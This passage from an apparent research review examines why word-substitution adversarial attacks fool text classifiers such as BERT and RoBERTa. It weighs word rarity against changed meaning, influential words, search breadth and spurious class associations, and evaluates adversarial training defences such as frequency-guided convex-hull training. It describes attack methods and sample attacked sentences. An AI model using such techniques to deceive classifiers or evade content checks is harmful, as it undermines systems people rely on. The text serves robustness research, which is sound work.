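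Schäfer and colleagues found that word pieces missing from the fine-tuning data did not reduce average accuracy. This does not settle whether noise in a rare word's few labelled examples makes a model unreliable, because the missing pieces had no labelled examples to mislead the model, and the frozen embeddings could not have learned from any. For a pre-trained classifier, a word that never occurs in the task data may be safer than one that occurs four times.

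Both main studies of attacked texts counted word frequency only in the task data. Words that are rare in film reviews are usually rare in general English too, so these counts cannot show which kind of rarity matters. Testing words that are rare in only one of the two would help, such as literary adjectives that critics seldom use, or film jargon that seldom occurs in books and encyclopedias. If BERT's errors depend on how often words occurred in its pre-training data, film jargon should cause more errors than its frequency in the reviews suggests, and literary adjectives should cause fewer.

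### Is rarity to blame, or the skew of the whole distribution?

Under the frequency hypothesis, the cause is the extreme imbalance of word frequencies, but most of the evidence concerns rarity. A model could handle a word badly because the word occurs only four times, or because other words occur half a million times. The mechanisms support these two separate claims to different degrees.

The noise in a word's class statistics depends only on the word's own count. For a neutral word with four occurrences, the estimated class proportion has a standard error of 0.25 whether the rest of the vocabulary is skewed or even. Skew matters indirectly, because common words take up most of the text and leave fewer occurrences for rare ones. If a collection of 6 million words divided its occurrences evenly among 100,000 distinct words, each would occur 60 times and have a standard error of 0.065. Under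 Zipf's law, the rarer nine-tenths occur about 13 times on average, which gives a standard error of 0.14. Collecting 100 times as much text would cut that to 0.014 for the same words, even though the distribution would be just as skewed.

The crowding that Gao and colleagues describe doesn't require skew either. In a large vocabulary with perfectly even frequencies, every word would be the wrong answer nearly all the time. They point out that even "is" makes up only about 1% of their translation data.

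Training with gradient descent makes the skew itself harmful. The most common word limits the step size, so a rare word's learning speed depends on the ratio between the two frequencies, and adding more text of the same kind doesn't change that ratio. In supporting experiments on photographs, Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent and Adam performed about equally well when all classes had the same number of images, but gradient descent fell behind when the class sizes followed Zipf's law. They also showed that imbalance alone isn't enough to cause the problem, because gradient descent can learn all the classes quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common with one another.

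Kunstner and Bach's analysis shows that more skewed word frequencies do not always slow the fall in average error. They let the frequency of the k-th word be proportional to 1/k^α, so that α = 1 is Zipf's law and a larger α means a steeper drop. For gradient descent, Zipf's law was the worst case, because rare words make up much of the text but the model learns them slowly. At α = 2, the number of steps needed to reduce average error no longer grew with vocabulary size, but only because rare words hardly ever occur. The model then learns the 1,000th word a million times more slowly than the most common one, compared with a thousand times under Zipf's law. An attacker who can choose the words would benefit from these failures on rare words, which barely affect the average.

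LeBrun and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of skew on whole sequences. They made some artificial languages more predictable than others by concentrating the probability on fewer next words. Models trained on the more predictable languages made larger errors, even on sentences with the same true probability. This suggests that the shape of the distribution matters as well as the sentence's rarity. But they varied the predictability of the next word, which is different from the overall skew of word frequencies.

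Researchers could test whether rarity alone makes words useful for attacks, or whether the skewed word distribution also contributes, by training two classifiers on different versions of a set of reviews. A chosen set of rare words would occur equally often, and with the same labels, in both versions. In the first, the other words would follow Zipf's law. In the second, researchers would replace many occurrences of each very common word with invented equivalents, which would flatten the distribution without changing the meaning. If the rare words were just as useful for attacking both classifiers, their rarity would be enough to explain the weakness. If they were less useful against the second, the skew would be part of the cause.

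## Why do attacks also succeed without rare words?

Attacks also succeed without rare words because classifiers make mistakes on common words too, and because some substitutes change what a text means. People who attacked a sentiment classifier by hand fooled it about half the time, using substitutes only slightly rarer than the words they replaced. There are four alternatives to the frequency hypothesis: substitutes change the meaning, a few words have too much influence, long searches uncover errors of any kind, and classifiers rely on word patterns that predict the label without carrying its meaning. Several of these could be true at once, and rarity could also contribute. The evidence again comes from small classifiers, mostly BERT and RoBERTa.

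### People as attackers

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa model. After three practice tasks, each worker received four IMDb reviews. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw the model's prediction after every round of changes, and the interface coloured each word by its saliency. Technical errors ruled out two submissions, leaving 170 texts.

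A second group of people rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. In a later paper, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin analysed the word choices in only those texts that had kept their sentiment. The table combines the two studies. Query counts are averages for successful texts that kept their sentiment, and the last two columns compare replaced words with their substitutes on the natural-log scale.

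| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries | Fall in log frequency | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The words crowdworkers replaced were typically about 1.8 times as common as their substitutes, compared with 12 times for TextFooler. Individual swaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.1 for the workers. If the differences followed a bell curve, the workers would have inserted a more common word in about 42% of their swaps, and TextFooler in about 17%.

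One reviewer complains about "one of the dullest movies" they have seen. A worker replaced "dullest" with "simplest", TextFooler replaced it with "neatest", and PSO replaced it with "deepest". RoBERTa labelled all three altered versions positive, while the human raters still found them clearly negative. All three substitutes are familiar words, though none means "dullest".

Only 58% of the human successes kept the sentiment, so roughly 28% of the human attempts (0.488 × 0.58) produced a clear error by the model. The gap in queries is also smaller than it looks, because the human figure leaves out the queries needed to colour the words by saliency, about one per word, or 200 for a 200-word review. BAE and TextFooler have to make such queries themselves to rank words, so the workers' advantage over these two attacks may be modest. The workers still needed far fewer queries than PSO.

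The two studies cover one dataset, one model and 170 texts, so the exact figures may not carry over to other kinds of writing. Typos also affect the frequency comparison. One of the workers' largest frequency gaps came from typing "i'am" for "i", so their deliberate choices may have been even closer in frequency to the original words.

### Successful and failed attacks

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found that word frequency fell no more in successful attacks than in failed ones. If a larger fall were what changed the model's answer, the successful attacks should have shown larger falls. The average fall was 0.5 in the workers' successful texts and 0.6 in their failed ones, 1.4 and 1.5 for Genetic, and 1.9 and 2.0 for BAE. TextFooler failed on only one text and PSO on none, so they add almost nothing to the comparison.

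Failed attacks replaced more words than successful ones, and their substitutions lowered word frequency by the usual amount. Among the texts that kept their sentiment, Genetic changed 14.0% of the words when it failed and 6.9% when it succeeded, while BAE changed 9.6% and 4.0%. This counts against a strong version of the frequency hypothesis, in which making a text rare enough is sufficient to fool the model.

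Rare words may still raise the chance of an error, even if attacks can succeed without them. An automated attack keeps the swaps that hurt the model most, so texts from both successful and failed attacks contain substitutes selected this way. Whether an attack succeeds may depend on the original review, because swaps that would change the model's answer on a borderline review can fail on one it labels with 99.9% confidence. Testing the effect of rarity therefore requires comparing rare and common substitutes in the same texts. Lu and colleagues did this by splitting the candidate substitutes by frequency, and the rarer group worked better.

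### An automated attack that inserts common words

Hauser and colleagues compared four attacks on BERT and found that one, BERT-Attack, mostly substitutes common words. Like BAE, BERT-Attack uses a masked language model to suggest words that fit the context. It has a much looser limit on how far the sentence may drift from the original, and it can replace up to 40% of the words. The table shows the median number of times the words occur in the training set. Yelp is a collection of business reviews, limited here to reviews under 80 words.

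| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Replaced words | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 85.0% | 736 | 18 |
| AG News | PWWS | 65.0% | 889 | 24 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 585 | 344 |
| AG News | BAE | 14.3% | 617 | 4 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 90.5% | 4,240 | 19 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 92.2% | 5,715 | 13 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 93.5% | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| Yelp | BAE | 31.5% | 4,601 | 44 |

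BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on Yelp, and its median substitute occurs 3,398 times. On AG News, BAE had the rarest substitutes and by far the lowest success rate. The attacks have different constraints, so the table can't isolate the effect of frequency, but it shows that an attack can succeed on most texts using mainly common words.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that BERT-Attack can choose more damaging words because its limits on substitutions are so loose, while attacks confined to similar words have to rely on ones the model has not learned. If so, rare words are useful mainly to an attacker who must keep close to the original meaning. Word frequency would then still play a role in the attacks that matter most, those that produce good synonyms. BERT-Attack's loose limits also allow swaps that change the meaning, and people judged that only 7% of its swaps preserved the meaning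 of the surrounding text.

### Has the model made a mistake?

If a substituted word turns praise into criticism, a model is right to change its label from positive to negative. Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving meaning and grammar, but later tests cast doubt on this. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered passages kept the meaning of the originals. On a scale where 4 means "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack averaged 2.70. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label to negative, which is a reasonable reading of the new sentence.

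The estimate by Hauser and colleagues that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning depends on how errors accumulate over several swaps. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid, and estimated the share as:

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) × vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and v is the share of single swaps that people judged to preserve meaning. For TextFooler, v was 24%, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid with one swap, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. The formula assumes that swaps are independent. They are not, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption makes the formula overestimate the share of valid attacks.

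But a swap can distort the meaning of a phrase without changing the correct label of the text. In the study by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, raters confirmed the original sentiment for 93% of TextFooler's successes on IMDb, where one bad synonym among 200 words rarely changes the overall sentiment. Swaps are more likely to change the correct label of a short text. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024), people who checked TextFooler's output found that the original label still applied to 80% of the AG News items and 69% of a set of one-line film reviews. Most successes are therefore real errors by the model, even though most of the swaps are poor synonyms. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, stress that attacks generate replacements without any guarantee that the label will still apply.

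Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98, and added a grammar checker. People now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply.

| Dataset | Task | Original TextFooler | Stricter version | Stricter version without the word-similarity limit |
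|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | Sentiment | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| One-line film reviews | Sentiment | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also had trouble collecting examples with the stricter attack. On SST-2, it succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 texts, or just under 5%.

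These results do not show that changed meaning caused all of the lost successes. Stricter limits also leave fewer candidate words to try, which makes any attack less successful. The limits may also remove many rare substitutes, in which case the frequency hypothesis would predict the same drop in success.

The successes that remain are harder to dismiss. In one, the stricter attack replaced "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. The meaning is almost the same, and "films" is one of the more common words in film reviews. Yoo and colleagues' public collection of attacked texts includes output from the stricter attack, so researchers could count how many of its successes made the word pairs rarer. If that share were high compared with random swaps under the same limits, it would be better evidence for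 the frequency hypothesis than counts from attacks that often change the meaning.

### Influential words

A classifier may give a few words so much weight that removing or inserting one of them determines the label. The crowdworkers' attacks offer some support for this. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found that an attack was more likely to succeed when the replaced words had a higher average saliency. The correlation was 0.26, which means saliency accounts for about 7% of the variation in success.

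The workers also targeted words that express approval or disapproval. About 23% of the words they replaced appear in a standard list of sentiment words, compared with 16% to 22% for the automated attacks. The shares varied more among the substitutes, at 21% for the workers and for PSO, 14% for TextFooler and Genetic, and 4% for BAE. But these shares did not differ significantly between successful and failed attacks, so the choice of sentiment words does not explain which attempts succeed.

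Xu and colleagues, whose paper became a journal article in 2025, measured the influence of every word in BERT's vocabulary. For each word w they computed:

κ(w) = texts whose label w can change / all texts tested

The texts are training examples that the model classifies correctly. A word counts as changing a label if replacing any single word in the text with it makes the model wrong, even if the replacement changes the text's meaning. An exact calculation took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 for one-line film reviews.

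| | AG News | One-line film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average κ over all words | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Level that 95% of words reach | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Level that the top 0.1% of words reach | 38.7% | 49.4% |

Attacks seem to succeed in two ways. About 30 words can each change the label of a large share of texts. But almost any word, common or rare, can change the label of at least one in 16 AG News items. This second result is most likely because the substitute replaces the one word the model was relying on. If so, these errors come from removing that word, and it hardly matters which word replaces it or how rare it is.

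In an appendix to the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues examined the ten most influential words for each task. For AG News, seven of the ten relate to technology, and "Linux" alone could change the label of 49% of the items. For film reviews, most of the ten are negative words such as "never". Xu and colleagues do not report how often these words appear in the training data, but "never" is certainly common in film reviews, and "Linux" is unlikely to be rare in technology news.

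SP-Attack changes one word in a text. It tries each of the 50 most influential words in every position and keeps the result that reads best and stays closest to the original. It succeeded against BERT on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of film reviews. In a sample of the altered texts, people judged that the original label still applied to 87% of the news items and 93% of the reviews. Other attacks also often change only one word. TextFooler did so in 17% of its successes against BERT on AG News and 49% on the film reviews.

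SP-Attack shows that common words can mislead BERT, but it is weaker evidence about near-synonyms. An ordinary word-level attack could not choose most of the words it uses, such as "Linux", which is not a synonym for anything in a sports report. Even when an attack does remove a key word, that word's influence doesn't fully explain the attack's success. In the baselines that Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues ran against RoBERTa, the most damaging synonyms did far more harm than random ones, although both baselines chose positions in the same way. The substitute must therefore matter as well as the word it replaces, and its rarity could be part of what makes it damaging.

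### Errors that a search turns up

No classifier is perfect, and an attack that can test hundreds of versions of a text needs only one failure. If each version had an independent chance e of fooling the model, the chance of at least one error among N versions would be:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

The random-synonym baseline gives a rough value for e. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb from 93.4% to 87.3%, so the model mislabeled about 6.5% of the reviews it had classified correctly. With e = 0.065, testing 50 versions of each review would fool the model on 97% of them. The real figure must be lower, because versions of the same review tend to succeed or fail together. Still, an attack can have a high success rate even if random swaps rarely fool the model and the model has no special weakness on rare words.

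The baseline that picks the most damaging synonym supports this explanation. It fooled RoBERTa on about 56% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. Its substitutes were on average no rarer than random ones, so its advantage came from searching among the synonyms.

An attack's success seems to depend more on the range of versions the search may try than on the search method. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search and Genetic's genetic search under identical limits on the one-line film reviews. Under TextFooler's usual limits, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts with 77 queries each, and the genetic search on 95.0% with 3,226. Under the strict limits, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Using at least 40 times as many queries raised the success rate by at most four percentage points, while loosening the limits raised it by more than 80.

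Many of the errors that attacks cause are also easy to undo. Hauser and colleagues took AG News items that attacks had altered to fool a BERT model trained with random word swaps, and masked 5% of the tokens at random. Combining the model's outputs over several masked copies restored the correct label in 63% of cases, averaged over three attacks. TextFooler typically changes about 24% of the words in an AG News item, so most of its substitutes would have remained in place. If the model had failed because it could not process those substitutes, masking so few tokens should not have restored the label so often. The result fits better with a search that stops as soon as the text crosses the boundary between two labels.

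This explanation does not easily account for the crowdworkers, who succeeded on about half the texts with very few attempts. The saliency colours narrowed their search, and their edits often changed the sentiment, but a blind search would be unlikely to do as well in so few attempts.

Search also doesn't explain why some candidates work better than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack tests 20 versions of a text, each with an independent 2% chance of success. It would succeed on 33% of texts. If rarer substitutes raised the chance per version to 6%, it would succeed on 71%. A search can therefore turn a modest effect of rarity into a large difference in attack success. This may be what happened in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, which provided equal numbers of rare and common candidates. If so, attacks succeed because they search many candidates, and word frequency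 partly determines which candidates cause errors.

### Patterns that predict without meaning

Classifiers learn whatever helps them predict the label, including patterns that a human reader would ignore. "Linux" mostly appears in technology stories, so giving it weight improves accuracy on ordinary news. But changing one word to "Linux" does not turn a sports report into a technology story, and Xu and colleagues conclude that BERT has probably learned a superficial correlation. They also noticed that inserting "online" repeatedly made BERT mistake business news for technology news. Errors caused by "never" are different, because that word does carry negative meaning in many reviews but receives too much weight.

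An attacker can exploit patterns of this kind even when they are weak. For example, a common word might appear in negative reviews 55% of the time. With 4,000 training occurrences, the standard error of that share is under one percentage point, so sampling error is too small to explain the pattern. In a classifier that simply counts words, each use of the word would multiply the odds of "negative" by 55/45, or 1.22. If an attack on a positive review swapped ten words that appear in positive reviews 55% of the time for ten that appear in negative reviews 55% of the time, the odds of "negative" would rise by a factor of 1.22²⁰, or about 55. That is enough to overturn a prediction made with 95% confidence, even though every word involved is common and almost neutral.

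Hauser and colleagues found the pattern that this explanation predicts, even though BERT does not simply count words. They checked in which class each word has its highest relative frequency. On Yelp, which has two classes, this was the correct class for 73% to 76% of the replaced words and 34% to 45% of the substitutes. On AG News, it was the correct class for 53% to 67% of the replaced words and 9% to 25% of the substitutes. They remark that nobody would be surprised if such swaps fooled a model that only counts words.

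The AG News figures are weaker evidence than they seem. With four classes, a word chosen without regard to class would be most typical of the correct one about 25% of the time, and TextFooler's substitutes were 24.6% of the time. On Yelp, chance is 50% and all four attacks fell below it, so their substitutes did lean towards the wrong label. But Hauser and colleagues did not compare the substitutes with unused candidates, so the lean could come partly from the synonym lists.

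The frequency hypothesis and its rival partly overlap, because a rare word can be strongly associated with one class by chance. An attacker can use such a word to mislead a model more than most common words would. The two explanations differ on the effect of more data. More examples of a rare word would weaken a chance association but make a real one, like that of "Linux", easier to learn. A study could separate the explanations by comparing substitutes that are equally associated with the wrong class but differ in frequency. If the rarer ones still did more damage, rarity would have an effect beyond class association.

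### Texts whose word pairs become more common

In their main count, Lu and colleagues found that 3.92% of successful attacks raised the average frequency of a text's word pairs. They list these 2-FA texts among the limitations of their study and say they do not fully understand why such texts exist.

Some 2-FA texts may only appear to be exceptions, because the measure averages raw counts and a single very common word pair can decide the label. Averaging the logarithms of the counts instead would show how many texts are still labelled 2-FA.

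The rest may have any of the causes described above. A swap such as "film" to "films" could raise the pair count and still fool the model if "films" is more typical of favourable reviews. A common antonym could raise the count and change the correct label. The attack's access to the model also seems to matter. Successes by the gradient-guided HotFlip against the LSTM on IMDb make up about a tenth of the overall 3.92%, though this is only one of 36 combinations of attack, model and dataset.

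Reading the 2-FA texts would be a good start. Human raters could identify those whose correct label had changed, and a simple count would show which substitutes lean towards the wrong class. The rival explanations could also apply to attacks outside this small group. Ordinary synonym swaps tend to create rarer word pairs, so an attack that succeeds by changing the meaning or removing an influential word will usually produce a 2-FD text too. By this measure, falling pair frequency cannot explain the 3.92% of successful attacks that raised pair frequency or the 2.58% that left it unchanged. It may or may not explain the other 93.5%.

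## Does training on rare sequences make a model harder to attack?

Training a classifier on rarer wording makes it harder to attack, and helps about as much as training it on the texts where its error is largest. Lu and colleagues showed this for a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. The result fits the frequency hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because their training also exposed the models to the synonyms that the attacks would later use, and random synonyms give some of the same protection.

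### Training on the worst text

Adversarial training nests one problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the altered version of a training text on which the model's loss, the measure of its error, is highest. The outer problem is to adjust the model so that its loss on that version falls:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in P(x) of L(F(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model F, x is a training text with correct label y, and P(x) is the set of texts that word substitution can produce from x.

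That set is too large to search in full. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives its size as 6^108 versions for an average IMDb review. Running an attack on every training text is possible but slow, and because the model keeps changing, the search has to start again on each pass through the data. Gradients would speed it up, but they describe the effect of small continuous changes, and replacing "good" with "decent" is a discrete change.

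### Mixing a word with its synonyms

Convex-hull training makes small steps possible by replacing each word's vector with a weighted mixture:

x̃ = w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The vectors s₀ to s_K belong to the word and its K synonyms. All possible mixtures of these vectors form their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For three words, the hull is a triangle. A point inside the triangle is not a real word, but a small change in the mixture weights causes a small change in the loss, so gradients can guide the search.

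Earlier methods searched a ball around the word's vector, or a box with sides parallel to the axes. Dong and colleagues argue that a ball can miss some synonyms, while a box includes a lot of space that contains none.

Lu and colleagues built on a version of convex-hull training from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE; Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). DNE starts from random weights and also mixes in synonyms of synonyms. When training corrects an error, every vector in the mixture moves in proportion to its weight, so "commendable" is corrected whenever "good" occurs in a review, even if "commendable" itself never does. Convex-hull training therefore already addresses one suspected weakness of rare words, their shortage of updates, however it chooses the weights.

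### Steering by frequency instead of loss

Lu and colleagues changed only how the inner search adjusts the weights. The gradient method, ADV-G, moves them towards higher loss, while the frequency method, ADV-F, moves them towards lower n-gram frequency:

- ADV-G: wⱼ ← wⱼ + α × scaled(slope of the loss with respect to wⱼ)
- ADV-F: wⱼ ← wⱼ − α × scaled(ΔΦₙ(sⱼ))

The step size α is 10, and "scaled" means dividing a list of values by the square root of the sum of their squares. ΔΦₙ(sⱼ) is the change in the text's average n-gram frequency when candidate j replaces the word. ADV-F1 calculates this change from the candidate's count in the training data. ADV-F2 adds the counts of the two pairs that the candidate would form with its left and right neighbours. Neither uses the label or the model.

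The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Count the n-grams in the training set.
2. Take a training text and give the candidates for each word random starting weights.
3. Mix the vectors, run the model on the mixtures, and record how its parameters should change to reduce the loss.
4. Add the mixtures' n-grams to the counts.
5. Adjust the weights with the rule above. Then subtract the smallest weight from all of them and divide by the total, so that they again add up to 1.
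6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for three rounds of search, then update the model once with the sum of the recorded changes.

Step 4 needs fractional counts, which Lu and colleagues get by multiplying the words' weights. If "truly" has a weight of 0.5 and the next word, "commendable", has a weight of 0.42, the count for "truly commendable" rises by 0.21. Candidates that the training uses heavily therefore become less rare, which can change the direction of the search.

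The table shows one ADV-F1 update for the word "good" and three synonyms, using invented counts. The update divides each count by 900, the square root of 800² + 400² + 100² + 0².

| Candidate | Count | Scaled count | Starting weight | After the step | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 800 | 0.889 | 0.40 | −8.49 | 0.00 |
| fine | 400 | 0.444 | 0.30 | −4.14 | 0.21 |
| decent | 100 | 0.111 | 0.20 | −0.91 | 0.37 |
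| commendable | 0 | 0.000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

A single update removes "good" from the mixture. The starting weights hardly matter, because a step size of 10 swamps them.

Because the rule uses raw counts, it barely distinguishes among the rarer candidates when one candidate is very common. With counts of 10,000, 40, 5 and 0, the three rarer candidates would each get about a third of the weight. ADV-F1 would then train the model on a nearly even blend of the word's synonyms, with little preference for the rarest. ADV-F2 should often do the same, since most substitutes form word pairs that never occur in the training set, so their counts tie at zero.

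### The results

Lu and colleagues attacked each trained model with PWWS, TextFooler and LocalSearch. The last column shows the average accuracy under attack across the three models and three attacks.

| Dataset | Training | CNN, unaltered texts | LSTM, unaltered texts | BERT, unaltered texts | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Standard | 88.7% | 87.4% | 94.1% | 10.7% |
| IMDb | ADV-G | 83.8% | 83.5% | 92.9% | 68.2% |
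| IMDb | ADV-F1 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 93.2% | 67.8% |
| IMDb | ADV-F2 | 87.6% | 86.5% | 93.3% | 69.3% |
| AG News | Standard | 92.0% | 92.8% | 94.7% | 59.1% |
| AG News | ADV-G | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 86.1% |
| AG News | ADV-F1 | 91.2% | 92.9% | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| AG News | ADV-F2 | 91.4% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 85.5% |

Training on adversarial examples chosen by frequency (ADV-F2) protected the models almost exactly as well as training on examples chosen by gradient (ADV-G). On IMDb, it also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews less. The CNN's accuracy fell 4.9 percentage points with ADV-G and 1.1 with ADV-F2.

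ADV-F2's small lead over ADV-G on IMDb comes mostly from BERT, where it averaged 66.3% under attack, compared with 62.3% for ADV-G. ADV-G was ahead by about a point on the LSTM. ADV-F2 beat ADV-F1 in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack, by 1.3 points on average. But the 18 results come from only six pairs of trained models, and Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, so ADV-F2's advantage is less certain than the count implies.

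They also pooled all the training texts from each method and sorted the n-grams by frequency. ADV-G had flattened the distribution much as ADV-F had, making rare n-grams more frequent and the most common ones less so. Random swaps usually lower word frequency too, so almost any training that mixes in synonyms would have this effect. The flattening is therefore weak evidence that gradient training works by supplying rare sequences.

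### The attacker's own synonyms

Lu and colleagues, following Zhou and colleagues, gave every defence the same substitution set, and the attacks used that set too. The models had therefore trained on the words the attacks would insert, an advantage a real defender would rarely have.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much it matters whether the defender has the attacker's synonym lists. The study defended BERT on AG News with three methods that need such lists: DNE, the similar method by Dong and colleagues (ASCC), and SAFER, which averages the model's output over randomly altered copies of a text. The attacker's lists came from counter-fitted embeddings, and the defender used either the same lists or separate ones from ordinary embeddings. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

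| Defence | Attacker's lists | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |

DNE added 25.8 points with the attacker's synonym lists and 9.6 with separate ones, so sharing the lists accounted for over 60% of its benefit. For the other two defenses, sharing accounted for a little over half. Even the separate lists overlapped considerably with the attacker's. About 70% of the words in the defender's lists also had entries in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's lists covered 73% of the defender's synonyms.

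ADV-G follows DNE's design, so its results probably depend on shared lists about as much as DNE's do, and ADV-F uses the same set-up. Lu and colleagues also seem to have run much milder attacks. Their undefended BERT kept 70.1% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, compared with 19.1% for Li and colleagues, who allowed up to 50 substitutes per word.

### How far do random synonyms get?

If exposure to synonyms is what makes a model harder to attack, synonyms chosen without regard to frequency should also help. As a control, Zhou and colleagues replaced every word of each training text with a random synonym. At test time, they averaged the model's output over randomly altered copies of the input.

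| Dataset | Model | PWWS: undefended | PWWS: random synonyms | PWWS: DNE | Genetic: undefended | Genetic: random synonyms | Genetic: DNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | CNN | 18.1% | 27.2% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| IMDb | LSTM | 0.2% | 37.7% | 82.3% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 77.2% |
| AG News | CNN | 35.0% | 78.2% | 85.7% | 12.1% | 51.7% | 85.2% |
| AG News | LSTM | 46.2% | 81.4% | 90.9% | 9.8% | 51.9% | 89.5% |

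On AG News, random synonyms gave about four-fifths of DNE's gain against PWWS and just over half against the Genetic attack. On IMDb, they gave less than half against PWWS and 15% or less against Genetic. Dong and colleagues saw the same contrast between short and long texts. Under the Genetic attack, random augmentation trailed their method by 46.0 points on IMDb but by only 7.8 on SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs. They attribute this to the number of possible versions of each text. Random sampling can cover a fair share of the versions that fool the model when the text is short, but it seldom finds them for a long review.

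A closer comparison for ADV-F is a method that keeps the convex hull but uses random weights instead of searching for them. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the search with random weights on IMDb, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 73.6% under PWWS and from 75.4% to 40.8% under Genetic. Random weights thus did nearly as well as searched ones against PWWS, the weaker attack. ADV-F2 reached 70.2% with the CNN and 72.0% with the LSTM under PWWS on the same dataset, although the two set-ups differ.

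Lu and colleagues' results don't include a comparison with random weights. ADV-F would probably beat random weights, because it kept pace with ADV-G even against LocalSearch, the strongest of their three attacks. But the worked update suggests that rarity isn't the only reason ADV-F would do better. The rule shifts weight away from the original word, which is usually the most common candidate, so the model trains more on the other candidates.

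### Augmentation with rarer copies

The best evidence that frequency itself matters comes from a simpler experiment by Lu and colleagues, which did include a random baseline. They made one altered copy of each AG News training text, replacing half its words with the substitutes that most reduced its n-gram frequency, and added the copies to the training set. They then attacked a CNN, an LSTM and BERT with PWWS.

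Training on copies with rarer word pairs protected models best and consistently beat training on copies chosen by single-word frequency. In the earlier version of the paper, sequences of two or three words worked best. With four-word sequences, the benefit was close to that of random augmentation, as expected when nearly any swap makes long sequences rarer.

Random copies also expose the model to synonyms, so exposure alone can't easily explain why the n = 2 copies did better. The obvious explanation is that their word pairs were rarer. Another is that choosing the rarest pairs favours awkward or ungrammatical combinations like "stunning by", and training on those may help against an attack that produces them. The result covers one dataset and one attack, and Lu and colleagues published it as a chart without exact numbers.

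### From a cure to a cause

A defence can work without showing what made the model vulnerable. Dong and colleagues describe a crude defence that merges all words connected by synonym links into one group, so that the model can't tell them apart. The model's accuracy on IMDb was 71.3% both with and without an attack. Swapping synonyms can't change its answer, whether the original weakness came from rare words, misleading class associations or anything else.

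Convex-hull training does something similar, but less drastically. Dong and colleagues took the word vectors from a model trained with their method, froze them, and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% under the Genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard vectors, so much of the protection comes from the vectors. Rare words may have gained most from the shared updates, as the frequency hypothesis would predict, but common synonyms also received them.

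Two experiments could separate these possibilities:

- Run ADV-F with the counts shuffled among each word's synonyms. If the model became just as robust, frequency would not be what made the method work. Reversing the sign, so that training favours common synonyms, would be a further check.
- Attack the trained models with rarer and more common substitutes separately, as Lu and colleagues did with untreated ones. Training that repairs a weakness on rare words should narrow the gap between the two groups, and ADV-F should narrow it more than training with random mixtures does.

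Lu and colleagues report neither, and no later study appears to have repeated ADV-F.

### Robust training since then

Later work has used frequency in training for other purposes. Xu and colleagues defend classifiers against single-word changes with three kinds of altered training text. One inserts random words, one uses gradients to choose the word, and one uses counts of how often each word occurs in each class. These counts reflect a word's association with a label more than its rarity. *Adam's Law* (2026) recommends the opposite of ADV-F for large language models. When two phrasings have the same meaning, it favors the more common one in both prompts and fine-tuning data, and it orders the fine-tuning data from rare to common. This is meant to improve performance on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't contradict the results on attacks.

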